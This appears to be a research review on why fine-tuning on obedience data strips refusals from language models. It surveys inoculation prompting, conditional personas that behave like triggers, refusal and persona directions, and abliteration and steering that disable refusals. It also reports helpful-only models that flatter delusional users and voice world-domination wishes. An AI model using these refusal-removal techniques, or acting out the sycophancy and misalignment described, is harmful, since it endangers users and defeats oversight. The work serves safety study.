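The third premise of the persona account concerns an answer to a particular request, so how much the answer tells us about a character depends on the situation too. Someone who shouts on a stage is less likely to be an angry person than someone who shouts in a library. Similarly, a prompt that orders the model to be obedient gives any character a reason to sound obedient, so obedient answers to it are weaker evidence that the Assistant is normally obedient.

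Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a training method. They fine-tuned the model with a system prompt that asked for the trait they did not want it to learn, then removed the prompt for testing. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. The model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals.

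The same method almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including insecure code, when the training prompt called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing flawed code. The prompt's meaning mattered, since a similarly worded prompt that did not mention flawed code did not reduce the misalignment.

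Tan and colleagues also tested whether a name alone could have this effect. They taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in both Spanish and capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, but "You are Alice." worked less well for capitals. Their explanation is that a suitable prompt makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

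The obedience data of Qi and colleagues has the same structure, because every example includes a system prompt that orders obedience. Suppose that, given this prompt, the ordinary Assistant would declare its obedience 30% of the time and the obedient character 90% of the time. The obedient character is then three times as likely to make the declaration. Without the prompt, the ordinary Assistant might make it only once in a thousand times, and the obedient character would be 900 times as likely to make it. A single unprompted declaration would then raise the probability of the obedient character from 1% to about 90%. On these invented figures, the order to obey makes each example much weaker evidence about the Assistant's general character, so the loss of refusals might be confined to conversations that include the order.

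Later work shows that this kind of confinement is real but unreliable. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, the trained model answered Hitler 31% of the time.

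The researchers then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the Hitler persona when the model had no system prompt, and several of the models never gave Hitler's name. With the training prompt restored, the persona appeared in close to 100% of answers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of answers in some runs and in none in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought it back. A different training prompt confined the persona much better, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

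*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related method. Prompts that negated the training prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour, and the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when certain cues are present. This extends the persona account, but the effect of opposite instructions doesn't fit it well, because an order never to adopt unexpected characters isn't evidence that the character is Hitler. The model seems to respond partly to the words these instructions share with the cue, as it might if it had learned a trigger rather than a fact about a character.

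It is also uncertain how well the obedience prompt would confine the change. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt protects better when it strongly produces the unwanted trait in the original model. The obedience prompt produced no full compliance with harmful requests before training, which suggests weak protection. However, the ten examples show an obedient manner, not harmful compliance, and the prompt may well produce that manner without training. Nobody knows whether the obedient manner or harmful compliance is the trait that matters here.

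A useful experiment would train one model on the ten examples with the obedience prompt and another on the same answers with a neutral prompt. Researchers would then test both models on harmless and harmful questions, using several prompts.

| Possible result | Bearing on the persona account |
|---|---|
| Under a neutral prompt, the model trained without the order to obey loses far more refusals | Supports it, because the order explained the answers away |
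| Both models lose refusals equally under a neutral prompt | Counts against it, because explaining the answers made no difference |
| A model gives its usual name and behaves normally under a neutral prompt, but answers harmful requests | Counts against it, because refusals fell without any visible change of character |
| Refusals fall under new descriptions of obedient characters that share no wording with the training prompt | Supports it, because the model responds to the character described |
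| Refusals fall under any prompt that shares words with the training prompt, including one that forbids blind obedience | Suggests a learned trigger |

Without a test under other prompts, the original results fit a general change of character, a conditional persona and a trigger equally well.

### How far a trained trait spreads

If training simply selected one character for every conversation, a trait learned on one subject should appear just as often on others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues measured how far this is true. They trained five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice or flatter the user on one subject, then counted how often the trait appeared on that subject and on new ones.

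They found that the two rates follow an approximate law:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

*p* is the share of answers that show the trait. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. The slope β describes how quickly the trait grows on the new subject as it grows on the trained one, and α shifts the whole line up or down.

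For flattery, the line was close to equality (α near 0 and β near 1). A model that flattered users in 84% of its answers on legal questions would flatter them in about 84% of its answers on finance. Unsafe advice generally spread less, with shallower slopes. In an invented example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on a new subject 50% of the time. Raising the medical rate to 98% would raise the rate on the new subject only to about 69%.

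For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell on roughly the same line. This may be because they all learned from similar text, in which the same traits tend to occur together in the same people. That explanation would fit the persona account, but the study doesn't test it. The law also has exceptions. When the researchers predicted each model's results from the other four, the typical prediction accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% in unsafe advice.

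Common settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, mostly moved models along the same line, so using them to reduce the spread of unsafe advice would also weaken what the model learned on the trained subject. Restricting training to a few layers did change the slope of the line for unsafe advice. From medical questions to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that freezing the early layers of Llama 2 prevented most of the damage from persona data. For flattery, however, the choice of layers made little difference.

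Obedience could behave like either trait. As with flattery, the model goes along with the user, which suggests that obedience learned on recipes and jokes might carry over almost completely to harmful requests. But safety training works directly against compliance with those requests, which may limit the spread. Researchers could settle the question by measuring obedience on harmless tasks and compliance with harmful ones throughout persona training. If plotting one measure against the other gave the same line for different models, researchers could predict the loss of refusals from the harmless tasks alone.

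### Damage to the whole repertoire

Besides changing which character a model plays, training might damage its ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (May 2026) call this persona-model collapse in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. For each of four large models, they compared the original with a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code. Each version answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters, with every question repeated ten times.

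The insecure-code models gave more extreme answers. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Answers also became less stable when the researchers asked the same character the same question again. On their measure of consistency, the insecure models lost 75% on average and the secure models lost 60%. Most of the instability therefore came with fine-tuning in general, and the harmful content added a smaller amount.

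General damage is unlikely to explain the rest. None of the insecure models did clearly worse on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that used the same answer format. In one of the Qwen models, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions after insecure training, most clearly in the last layers.

Costa and Vicente also report a result that a switch to a darker character doesn't explain. When they told the original models to play a toxic character, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly all moral values highly, even though they gave harmful answers elsewhere. But a change of character and damage to the repertoire can happen together, and the researchers present collapse as an addition to the persona account.

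Collapse may be another way that obedience data removes refusals. The model might no longer keep the careful Assistant distinct from characters who would comply, so that neither clearly determines its answers. Giving an obedience-trained model the same questionnaire would test this. If the 100 characters remained as distinct and consistent as they are after ordinary fine-tuning, collapse would be an unlikely cause. Because instability also appeared after training on secure code, a milder form of this damage may contribute when ordinary data weakens refusals.

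### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, a simple mechanism selects which character the model plays, and this selection can serve a goal that none of the characters has.

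They think it goes too far to say that fine-tuning is only updating on evidence, as in the invented calculation. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any chat, it always changed the subject, even though it was not writing the Assistant's lines. A pure text predictor would have continued the list. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or safety training may have added something that does not belong to any character.

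A commenter on LessWrong doubts that the evidence supports the account. The commenter argues that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on it had left models well behaved, the account's supporters could have explained that too. The commenter asks for surprising predictions made in advance. One of the essay's authors replies that the flaws in the training code look deliberate, and that the archaic bird names could hardly have suggested the present day. The commenter accepts that the bird example is harder to explain away.

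The objection is stronger for obedience data. If the trained model refuses under a neutral prompt, a supporter can say that the order to obey accounted for the answers in training, so they were not evidence about the model's character. If it complies, the supporter can say that the model has become the obedient character. The account can be tested here only if its supporters predict one of these outcomes before seeing the result.

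An account based on characters from pre-training may also explain refusals poorly. Marks and colleagues note that later training creates a few features that the base model lacks (under 1% in one comparison), some of which relate to refusal. They also allow that training might add something like a content filter on whatever the current character would write. If refusals depend partly on such a filter, obedience data could remove them without changing the Assistant's character, and giving the model a new character might not remove them.

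## Where persona and refusal meet inside the network

If obedience data works by changing the model's character, the new character should show up in the model's activations and interfere with whatever produces a refusal. If the data instead disables something like a content filter, the refusal signal itself should weaken. Researchers can look for both effects because many traits and behaviours correspond to directions in the activations.

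### Directions, steering and projecting out

A chat model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. A direction is another list of the same length.

To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers record the activations *h* at some layer for a set of texts *P* that show the behaviour and a set *N* that do not. They then subtract one average from the other:

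$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Anything the two sets have in common cancels out. Everything that distinguishes them stays in, including differences the researchers did not intend.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs. Projecting out removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{projecting out: } h \leftarrow h - \langle h, \hat v\rangle\, \hat v$$

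Here α sets the strength, and *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1. The projection ⟨*h*, *v̂*⟩ measures how far the activations extend along the direction. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and both *v* and *v̂* are (1, 0), the projection is 3. Steering with α = 2 then gives (5, 4), and projecting out the direction gives (0, 4).

Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions of 4,096 numbers each almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

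### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, between the end of the request and the start of the answer, and kept the direction that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests. When they projected that direction out at every layer, the models answered harmful requests they normally refused. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

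The same removal can be made permanent by editing the weights. In Llama 2 7B, this edit produced an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with Meta's default one. The prompt must therefore work partly through a mechanism that the removal does not affect. Further tests suggested that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the difference.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering with any of them had much the same effect. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in two ways: their content is harmful, and the model is about to refuse them. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work from 2025 that separated the two, finding one direction at the end of the request that tracked harmfulness and another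 just after the request that tracked refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues applied the same subtraction to character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model answers the same questions under two prompts, one calling for a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and the other calling for its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of remaining answers. Researchers use these vectors to steer models, track changes during fine-tuning and screen training data.

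Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four of these vectors at 17 points in the pre-training of Olmo 3. The earliest appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. This fits the persona selection model's premise that the characters come from pre-training.

The results also suggest that refusals and character traits can change separately. Olmo 3 gained nearly all of its refusals in supervised training, but that stage did not make the model harder to steer towards evil or sycophancy. It became resistant to those two traits during preference optimisation.

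### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from its default character in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026). They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all the roles. It lies close to the main dimension along which the roles differ, which has roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other.

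A model's position on the axis affects how often it gives harmful answers. The three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of jailbreaks that assigned a persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. Steering the models towards the Assistant reduced the rate substantially, usually because they gave a harmless answer instead of refusing outright. In one conversation, a Qwen model told to play an insider-trading broker gave unethical information at first. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought its activations back into the Assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

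But distance from the Assistant only partly predicts how a model behaves. Lu and colleagues gave one of the models a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The correlation between its position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that position accounts for, about 15% to 27%. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as the demon.

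The researchers also tried to keep models near the Assistant by "activation capping":

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The formula raises the projection on the axis to τ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying the formula at several neighbouring layers cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

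### Steering towards a compliant persona

These studies treat persona and refusal separately. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (ICML workshop, June 2026), Zhong and Li manipulated both at once in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To extract a "compliant" direction, they wrote eight prompts instructing the model to give complete, direct answers and eight instructing it to withhold information, lecture or refuse. They measured the activations at the last token before the answer.

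They then gave the models 313 harmful requests under an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt and added the compliant direction at layer 20. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase near the start. Any other answer counted as compliance if either of two classifiers judged it harmful, and as "degenerate" if neither did. Each cell below gives the percentages of refusing, compliant and degenerate answers, in that order.

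| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9 |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| Same, then projected out at layer 20 | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5 |
| Same, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8 | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5 |
| Same, then projected out at layer 24 | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3 | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9 |
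| Same, then a random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0 | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4 |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 / 95.8 / 1.6 | 23.0 / 66.1 / 10.9 |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 / 30.7 / 26.5 | 69.6 / 16.9 / 13.4 |
| Same, with the refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 / 24.6 / 9.9 | 70.0 / 18.5 / 11.5 |

Steering almost eliminated Llama's refusals, and projecting out the compliant direction at layer 20 brought them back to 96.8%. Qwen refused less often to begin with, and steering cut its refusals by about half. The same removal restored nearly all of the lost refusals.

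The layer-20 result is less informative than it looks. Zhong and Li add the direction and project it out at the same layer, one step straight after the other:

$$(h + \alpha v) - \langle h + \alpha v, \hat v\rangle\, \hat v = h - \langle h, \hat v\rangle\, \hat v$$

The steering cancels completely, leaving an unsteered model without its natural compliant component, so its refusal is unsurprising. Projecting out at layer 18 restored nothing, but that step comes before the steering and could not have undone it.

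Layer 22 provides a better test, because layers after the steering point have already processed the steered activations by then. Projecting out the compliant direction there brought Llama's refusal rate back to 85.9%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 1.6%. (The study's text places the random control at layer 20, but its tables list one only at layer 22.) By layer 24, the steering had already had more of its effect, and removing the direction restored only about half of the refusals.

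A random direction is a weak control. On average it accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length of Llama's activations, so removing it changes almost nothing. Removing the direction of an unrelated trait, such as humour, would be a stricter comparison.

### Computed but not expressed

Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes the refusal signal, but that the compliant persona keeps it from being expressed in the answer. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. If steering had only stopped the signal from forming, adding it at layer 14 should also have restored refusals.

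The evidence from layer 14 is doubtful. Its 95.8% compliance rate comes almost entirely from one classifier, Llama Guard, which flagged 98.1% of the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers as containing almost no harmful information, with an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, lower than the unsteered model's 0.05. Some of the answers may have been unusually worded refusals.

Steering at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers compute before the answer begins, so any refusal signal formed in those layers must still be present. This follows from where the researchers chose to steer. But fine-tuning can change the weights in every layer, so it could prevent the signal from forming at all.

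Llama also did not reliably help an attacker once it stopped refusing, since only 42% of its steered answers counted as compliance. Another 56% were labelled degenerate, and Zhong and Li describe these as typically incoherent or off-topic. But the label covers any answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful, and a quarter of the unsteered Qwen's answers received it. Both steered models stayed coherent on all 50 harmless test questions. In *Safety at One Shot*, the same Llama model complied about twice as often after training on obedience data. The tests differ, but fine-tuning may teach a model to carry out harmful requests as well as to stop refusing them.

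### Directions at nearly right angles

Zhong and Li also measured the angles between the compliant direction, the refusal direction and their own version of the Assistant Axis at layer 20.

| Pair of directions | Cosine in Llama | Cosine in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant and Assistant | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Refusal and Assistant | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The compliant direction points slightly towards the Assistant and the refusal direction slightly away from it, with small cosines in both cases. The signs would be reversed if, as in a simple version of the persona account, refusals disappeared because an obedient character displaced the Assistant. The measured signs make sense if the Assistant is above all helpful, since the compliant prompts describe a knowledgeable expert who answers fully. Because the cosines are small, a model could become much more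 compliant while hardly moving along the Assistant Axis, and capping along that axis would then do little to stop it.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, offer different evidence against the simple version. They used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B answering as itself, playing one of four characters (including a janitor and a dog) and writing stories. At the three layers they examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the role-played characters, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The model seems to build the characters it plays on top of the Assistant. These characters came from prompts, so a character created by fine-tuning could be different.

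The near-right angle between the compliant and refusal directions is weaker evidence of their independence than it may seem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest persona vectors in Olmo 3 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet already steered the same traits. Strong steering also magnifies a small overlap. Zhong and Li added the compliant direction at three times a reference length. Because its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 in Llama, this pushes activations against the refusal direction by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 reference lengths. They do not report whether that is enough to cancel an ordinary refusal signal. Direct cancellation is probably not the full explanation, because Qwen had a larger overlap than Llama but lost fewer refusals.

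The compliant direction also may not represent a persona. Half of the prompts used to extract it order the model to withhold, deflect or refuse, so it may only track whether the model is about to answer. The refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless requests, so it partly tracks harm. The experiment might then show only that a model can recognise a harmful request without declining it, which the work summarised in *Minionese* had already found. A better test of whether character matters would use a direction extracted from everyday conversations with a loyal servant and an independent adviser, with no mention of withholding answers.

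### What fine-tuning does to these signals

The best evidence on whether refusal signals survive fine-tuning comes from training on ordinary data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained the same two models on 100 examples from Alpaca. Training all of Llama's weights raised the success rate of attacks on it from 6.2% to 75.4%, but with LoRA the rate was only 2.4%. The full training also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%, which is unusual damage for such a small, ordinary dataset.

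Guo and colleagues then checked at each layer whether the model favoured a refusing or a compliant first word, using a version of Llama they had first trained on about 10,000 extra refusals. After the Alpaca training, the refusing words still gained strength through the later layers, but the compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the idea that the refusal signal is still present after the training but is weaker than the signal to comply.

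Copying the final layer's activations from the model before the Alpaca training into the model after it restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence of where the change happened. After the final layer, the model only converts its activations into scores for each possible word, so copying them almost guarantees the original preference.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated harm from compliance more cleanly. They extracted a compliance direction by comparing harmful answers with refusals to the same requests, so the harmfulness of the request stayed constant. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but its activations on harmful requests had moved clearly towards compliance.

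In other cases the refusal signal itself changes. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, re-extracted the refusal direction at several points while training three models on reasoning and dialogue. It drifted most during the first pass over the data, and strongly in the deeper layers. Penalising changes in the activations along the original direction reduced the loss of safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless audio cut one model's projection on the refusal direction from about 186 to about 8 in a late layer. Training that model on transcripts of the same material preserved the signal. Whether the signal survives therefore depends on the data and the model, so results from Alpaca can't show whether it survives training on obedience data.

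Persona directions can also affect refusals during fine-tuning. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy. In some runs they added the matching persona vector throughout training, so that training would shift the weights less toward the trait, and removed it for testing. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained without the vector, its attack success rate was 61% after the hallucination data and 8% after the sycophancy data. Adding the hallucination vector at full strength during training on the hallucination data lowered the rate from 61% to 22%, although the model still hallucinated in nearly all its answers.

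A persona vector can therefore affect refusals more than the trait it is named after. Steering with the sycophancy vector changed attack success only modestly, even though sycophancy seems closer to obedience, and the direction of the change varied between models and tests. Each result comes from a single run.

### The missing measurement

A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the obedience examples and another, as a control, on the same tasks with plain answers. Researchers would then give both models harmful requests, under the persona prompt and under a neutral one, and record each model's projections on the compliance, refusal and Assistant directions at every layer. They would also need to extract the directions again from the trained models, because of the drift that Du and colleagues found.

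*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) compares the original Llama 3 8B with versions fine-tuned at several levels of risk. In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the activations for safe and unsafe answers stayed almost unchanged at every level. But distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones is different from preparing to refuse, and a single head late in the network can't show how a persona interacts with refusal.

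*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) avoids the drift by feeding trained models' answers to the original model and measuring that model's activations along seven persona vectors and the Assistant Axis. This keeps the directions the same for every comparison. The same method would show whether models trained on obedience data give answers that resemble those of a different character, but it could not reveal a refusal signal that did not affect the answer.

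It is important to measure every layer because a change can begin in one layer and take effect in another. In the biography experiment of Zheng and colleagues, the shift in activations began in the bottom layers and carried upward, which fits their finding that freezing early layers protected refusals. Obedience training might therefore alter early layers in a way that strengthens a compliant signal in much later ones, where the steering experiment found its effect.

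Projections alone would show only that the signals change together, so researchers would also have to remove the compliance direction from the late layers of the obedience-trained model, and remove an unrelated trait's direction as a control. If refusals returned only when they removed the compliance direction, the gate would explain the effect of obedience data as well as the effect of steering. If the refusal signal had already disappeared in the middle layers, removing the compliance direction would not restore refusals, and the training would have damaged the computation of refusal itself.

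## What absolute obedience would mean, and whether these models have it

A model can answer every harmful request without being obedient. To obey is to do something because someone ordered it, so an obedient model changes its behaviour when its orders change. An ordinary safety test can't distinguish a model that obeys everyone from one that has stopped refusing, because every request in the test is an order to help and both models get the same score.

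### A definition and a test

A model is unconditionally obedient to a person if it carries out every order that person gives, including orders to stop, keep quiet or refuse. If the person orders it to refuse harmful requests, an obedient model will refuse them, while a model that has merely lost its ability to refuse will still answer.

The size of the change measures obedience on this point:

$$G = q_{\text{answer}} - q_{\text{refuse}}$$

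Here *q* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, measured first under an order to answer everything and then under an order to refuse harmful requests. A model that answers 95% under the first order and 5% under the second has a gap *G* of 0.9. If it answers 95% under both, the gap is 0.

The test also needs harmless requests, because a model could close up entirely when it reads the word "refuse". Suppose two models each refuse 95% of harmful requests under the order, but one refuses 5% of harmless requests and the other 90%. The second has not done what the order asked. A standard measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of request is

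$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate, harmful}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate, harmless})$$

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The first model scores about 3.3 and the second about 0.4. This matters in practice. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that, across 13 models, changing the system prompt reliably changed how willing a model was to refuse, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it told unsafe requests from safe ones.

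A model can't learn the difference between obeying and always answering from Qi and colleagues' data. The declarations describe an agent that gives up its own principles but can still apply one the user supplies, so it would refuse if ordered to. But all five everyday tasks ask for content, and every answer supplies it. A model that obeys orders and a model that produces whatever the latest message asks for would give the same ten answers, so the training objective scores them equally. The larger set of 100 persona examples has the same limitation because every example is a task.

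### Other reasons for complying

Sycophancy, or eagerness to please, is easy to mistake for obedience because people usually order what they want. The two lead to different behavior when someone orders a thing they won't enjoy. Suppose a user believes that his television sends him secret messages, and he tells the model to say bluntly when he is wrong. An obedient model will tell him that this belief is wrong, while a sycophantic one is likely to agree with it.

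A model might also comply out of something like conviction. If its character included the view that adults are entitled to any information they ask for, it would answer harmful requests consistently and defend its answers afterwards, but it might object if ordered to refuse. Obedience is therefore separate from endorsing compliance, and can exist without it, as when a soldier carries out an order he hates.

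The table shows what each kind of model should do in conversations where the user asks for something harmful.

| Kind of model | Developer has ordered it to refuse | User has ordered it to refuse | User asks afterwards whether the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient to the developer | Refuses | Refuses, unless the developer forbids refusing | Could go either way |
| Obedient to the user | Complies | Refuses | Could go either way |
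| Broken refusals | Complies | Complies | May well express regret |
| Eager to please | Complies if the user seems keen | Guesses what the user really wants | Gives the reply the user seems to want |
| Complies on principle | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle | Defends the answer |

### When the developer and the user disagree

A model can't be absolutely obedient to two people at once, because their orders may conflict. If a company's system prompt forbids an answer and a user demands it, the model can't obey both. "Absolutely obedient" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose orders come first.

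The persona prompt used by Qi and colleagues instructs the model to be "absolutely obedient to the user". Taken literally, this means the agent should help with a harmful request even if the developer has told it not to. Adding an order to refuse to the system prompt therefore can't distinguish this agent from a model with broken refusals, because both would comply with the harmful request. But the order to obey the user is also in the system prompt, which the developer controls. A model that was obedient to the developer would stop putting the user first once the developer replaced that prompt.

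In a test of obedience to the user, the user has to give the order to refuse. But a later harmful request from the same person could count as a new order that cancels the first, so the user would have to say in advance that the first order stands whatever they ask next. The user could instead quote a harmful request and order the model to decline it, all in a single message. This avoids the conflict but makes the test too easy, because a model with broken refusals might write the refusal as it would any other text.

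### Helpful-only models under an order to refuse

The fullest evidence comes from helpful-only models, which are meant to comply with everything. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) say leading AI companies use such models internally to look for alignment failures, and they released a public one under the same name. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from the research programmes MATS and Anthropic Fellows, tested five: a 32-billion-parameter Jinx model, helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and a Qwen3.5 model with the refusal direction removed from its weights ("abliteration").

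Most of the five models kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. By the definition above, then, most of them are not obedient to the developer. Obedience to the user would explain this result, but it doesn't explain the other results well. For example, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused users' harmful requests even when it had not been told to refuse.

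Four of the five models, all except Sonnet 4.5, supported users who expressed delusions. Nobody had told them to agree, so this looks like sycophancy rather than obedience. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse can also teach it not to question what the user says.

Jinx, the abliterated Qwen and Sonnet 4 also showed some emergent misalignment. Jinx was the worst. Its responses suggested crimes to users, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes included invented system instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned responses much less often, and most of them expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist people better.

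A model that has lost the ability to refuse may still not answer candidly. Qwen models avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 refused about 21% of questions on these topics and gave the party's line on another 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none but gave the party's line on 96.5%, so people who asked these questions learned no more than before.

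The training behind most of these models isn't public, so the researchers also made their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of complying with harmful requests, first by supervised training and then by reinforcement learning, with mathematics problems added to preserve general ability. These models developed many of the same faults. They were sycophantic and hard to steer with an order to refuse, and their misalignment generally grew as training went on.

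As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful-compliance data with the same amount of harmless data and repeated the supervised stage. Harmful compliance stayed low, and they saw no egregious misalignment. The harmful examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, therefore seem to have caused the problems. But the control provides little evidence about identity-shifting data, because ordinary harmless data contains no obedient persona. A third dataset combining harmless tasks with the obedient persona would have made the comparison directly relevant.

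Harmless data can increase misalignment in a model that has already lost its refusals. Wang and colleagues found that further training on some harmless data written by people, or on examples of gaming a test, raised the misalignment of their helpful-only GPT-4o from 7% to as much as three times that level. They do not know whether other models would react the same way.

### What a model's regret shows

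After answering harmful requests, Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disowned their answers when the user questioned them. The researchers' own models did so very often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned helpful-only behaviour deeply and had no coherent identity to match it.

A commenter on the post concluded instead that refusing must be a surface habit if training can remove it so easily. One of the researchers replied that the models' regret suggests the opposite, that not refusing is the surface habit and the models return to their earlier values under questioning. The two agreed that a model's sense of ethics might lie deeper than its decision to refuse.

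The regret could also be sycophancy. A user who asks whether an answer was appropriate is hinting that it wasn't, and a sycophantic model would apologise whatever values it had kept. Asking the same question in an approving tone would help to separate the two explanations. If the regret disappeared, it was probably sycophantic.

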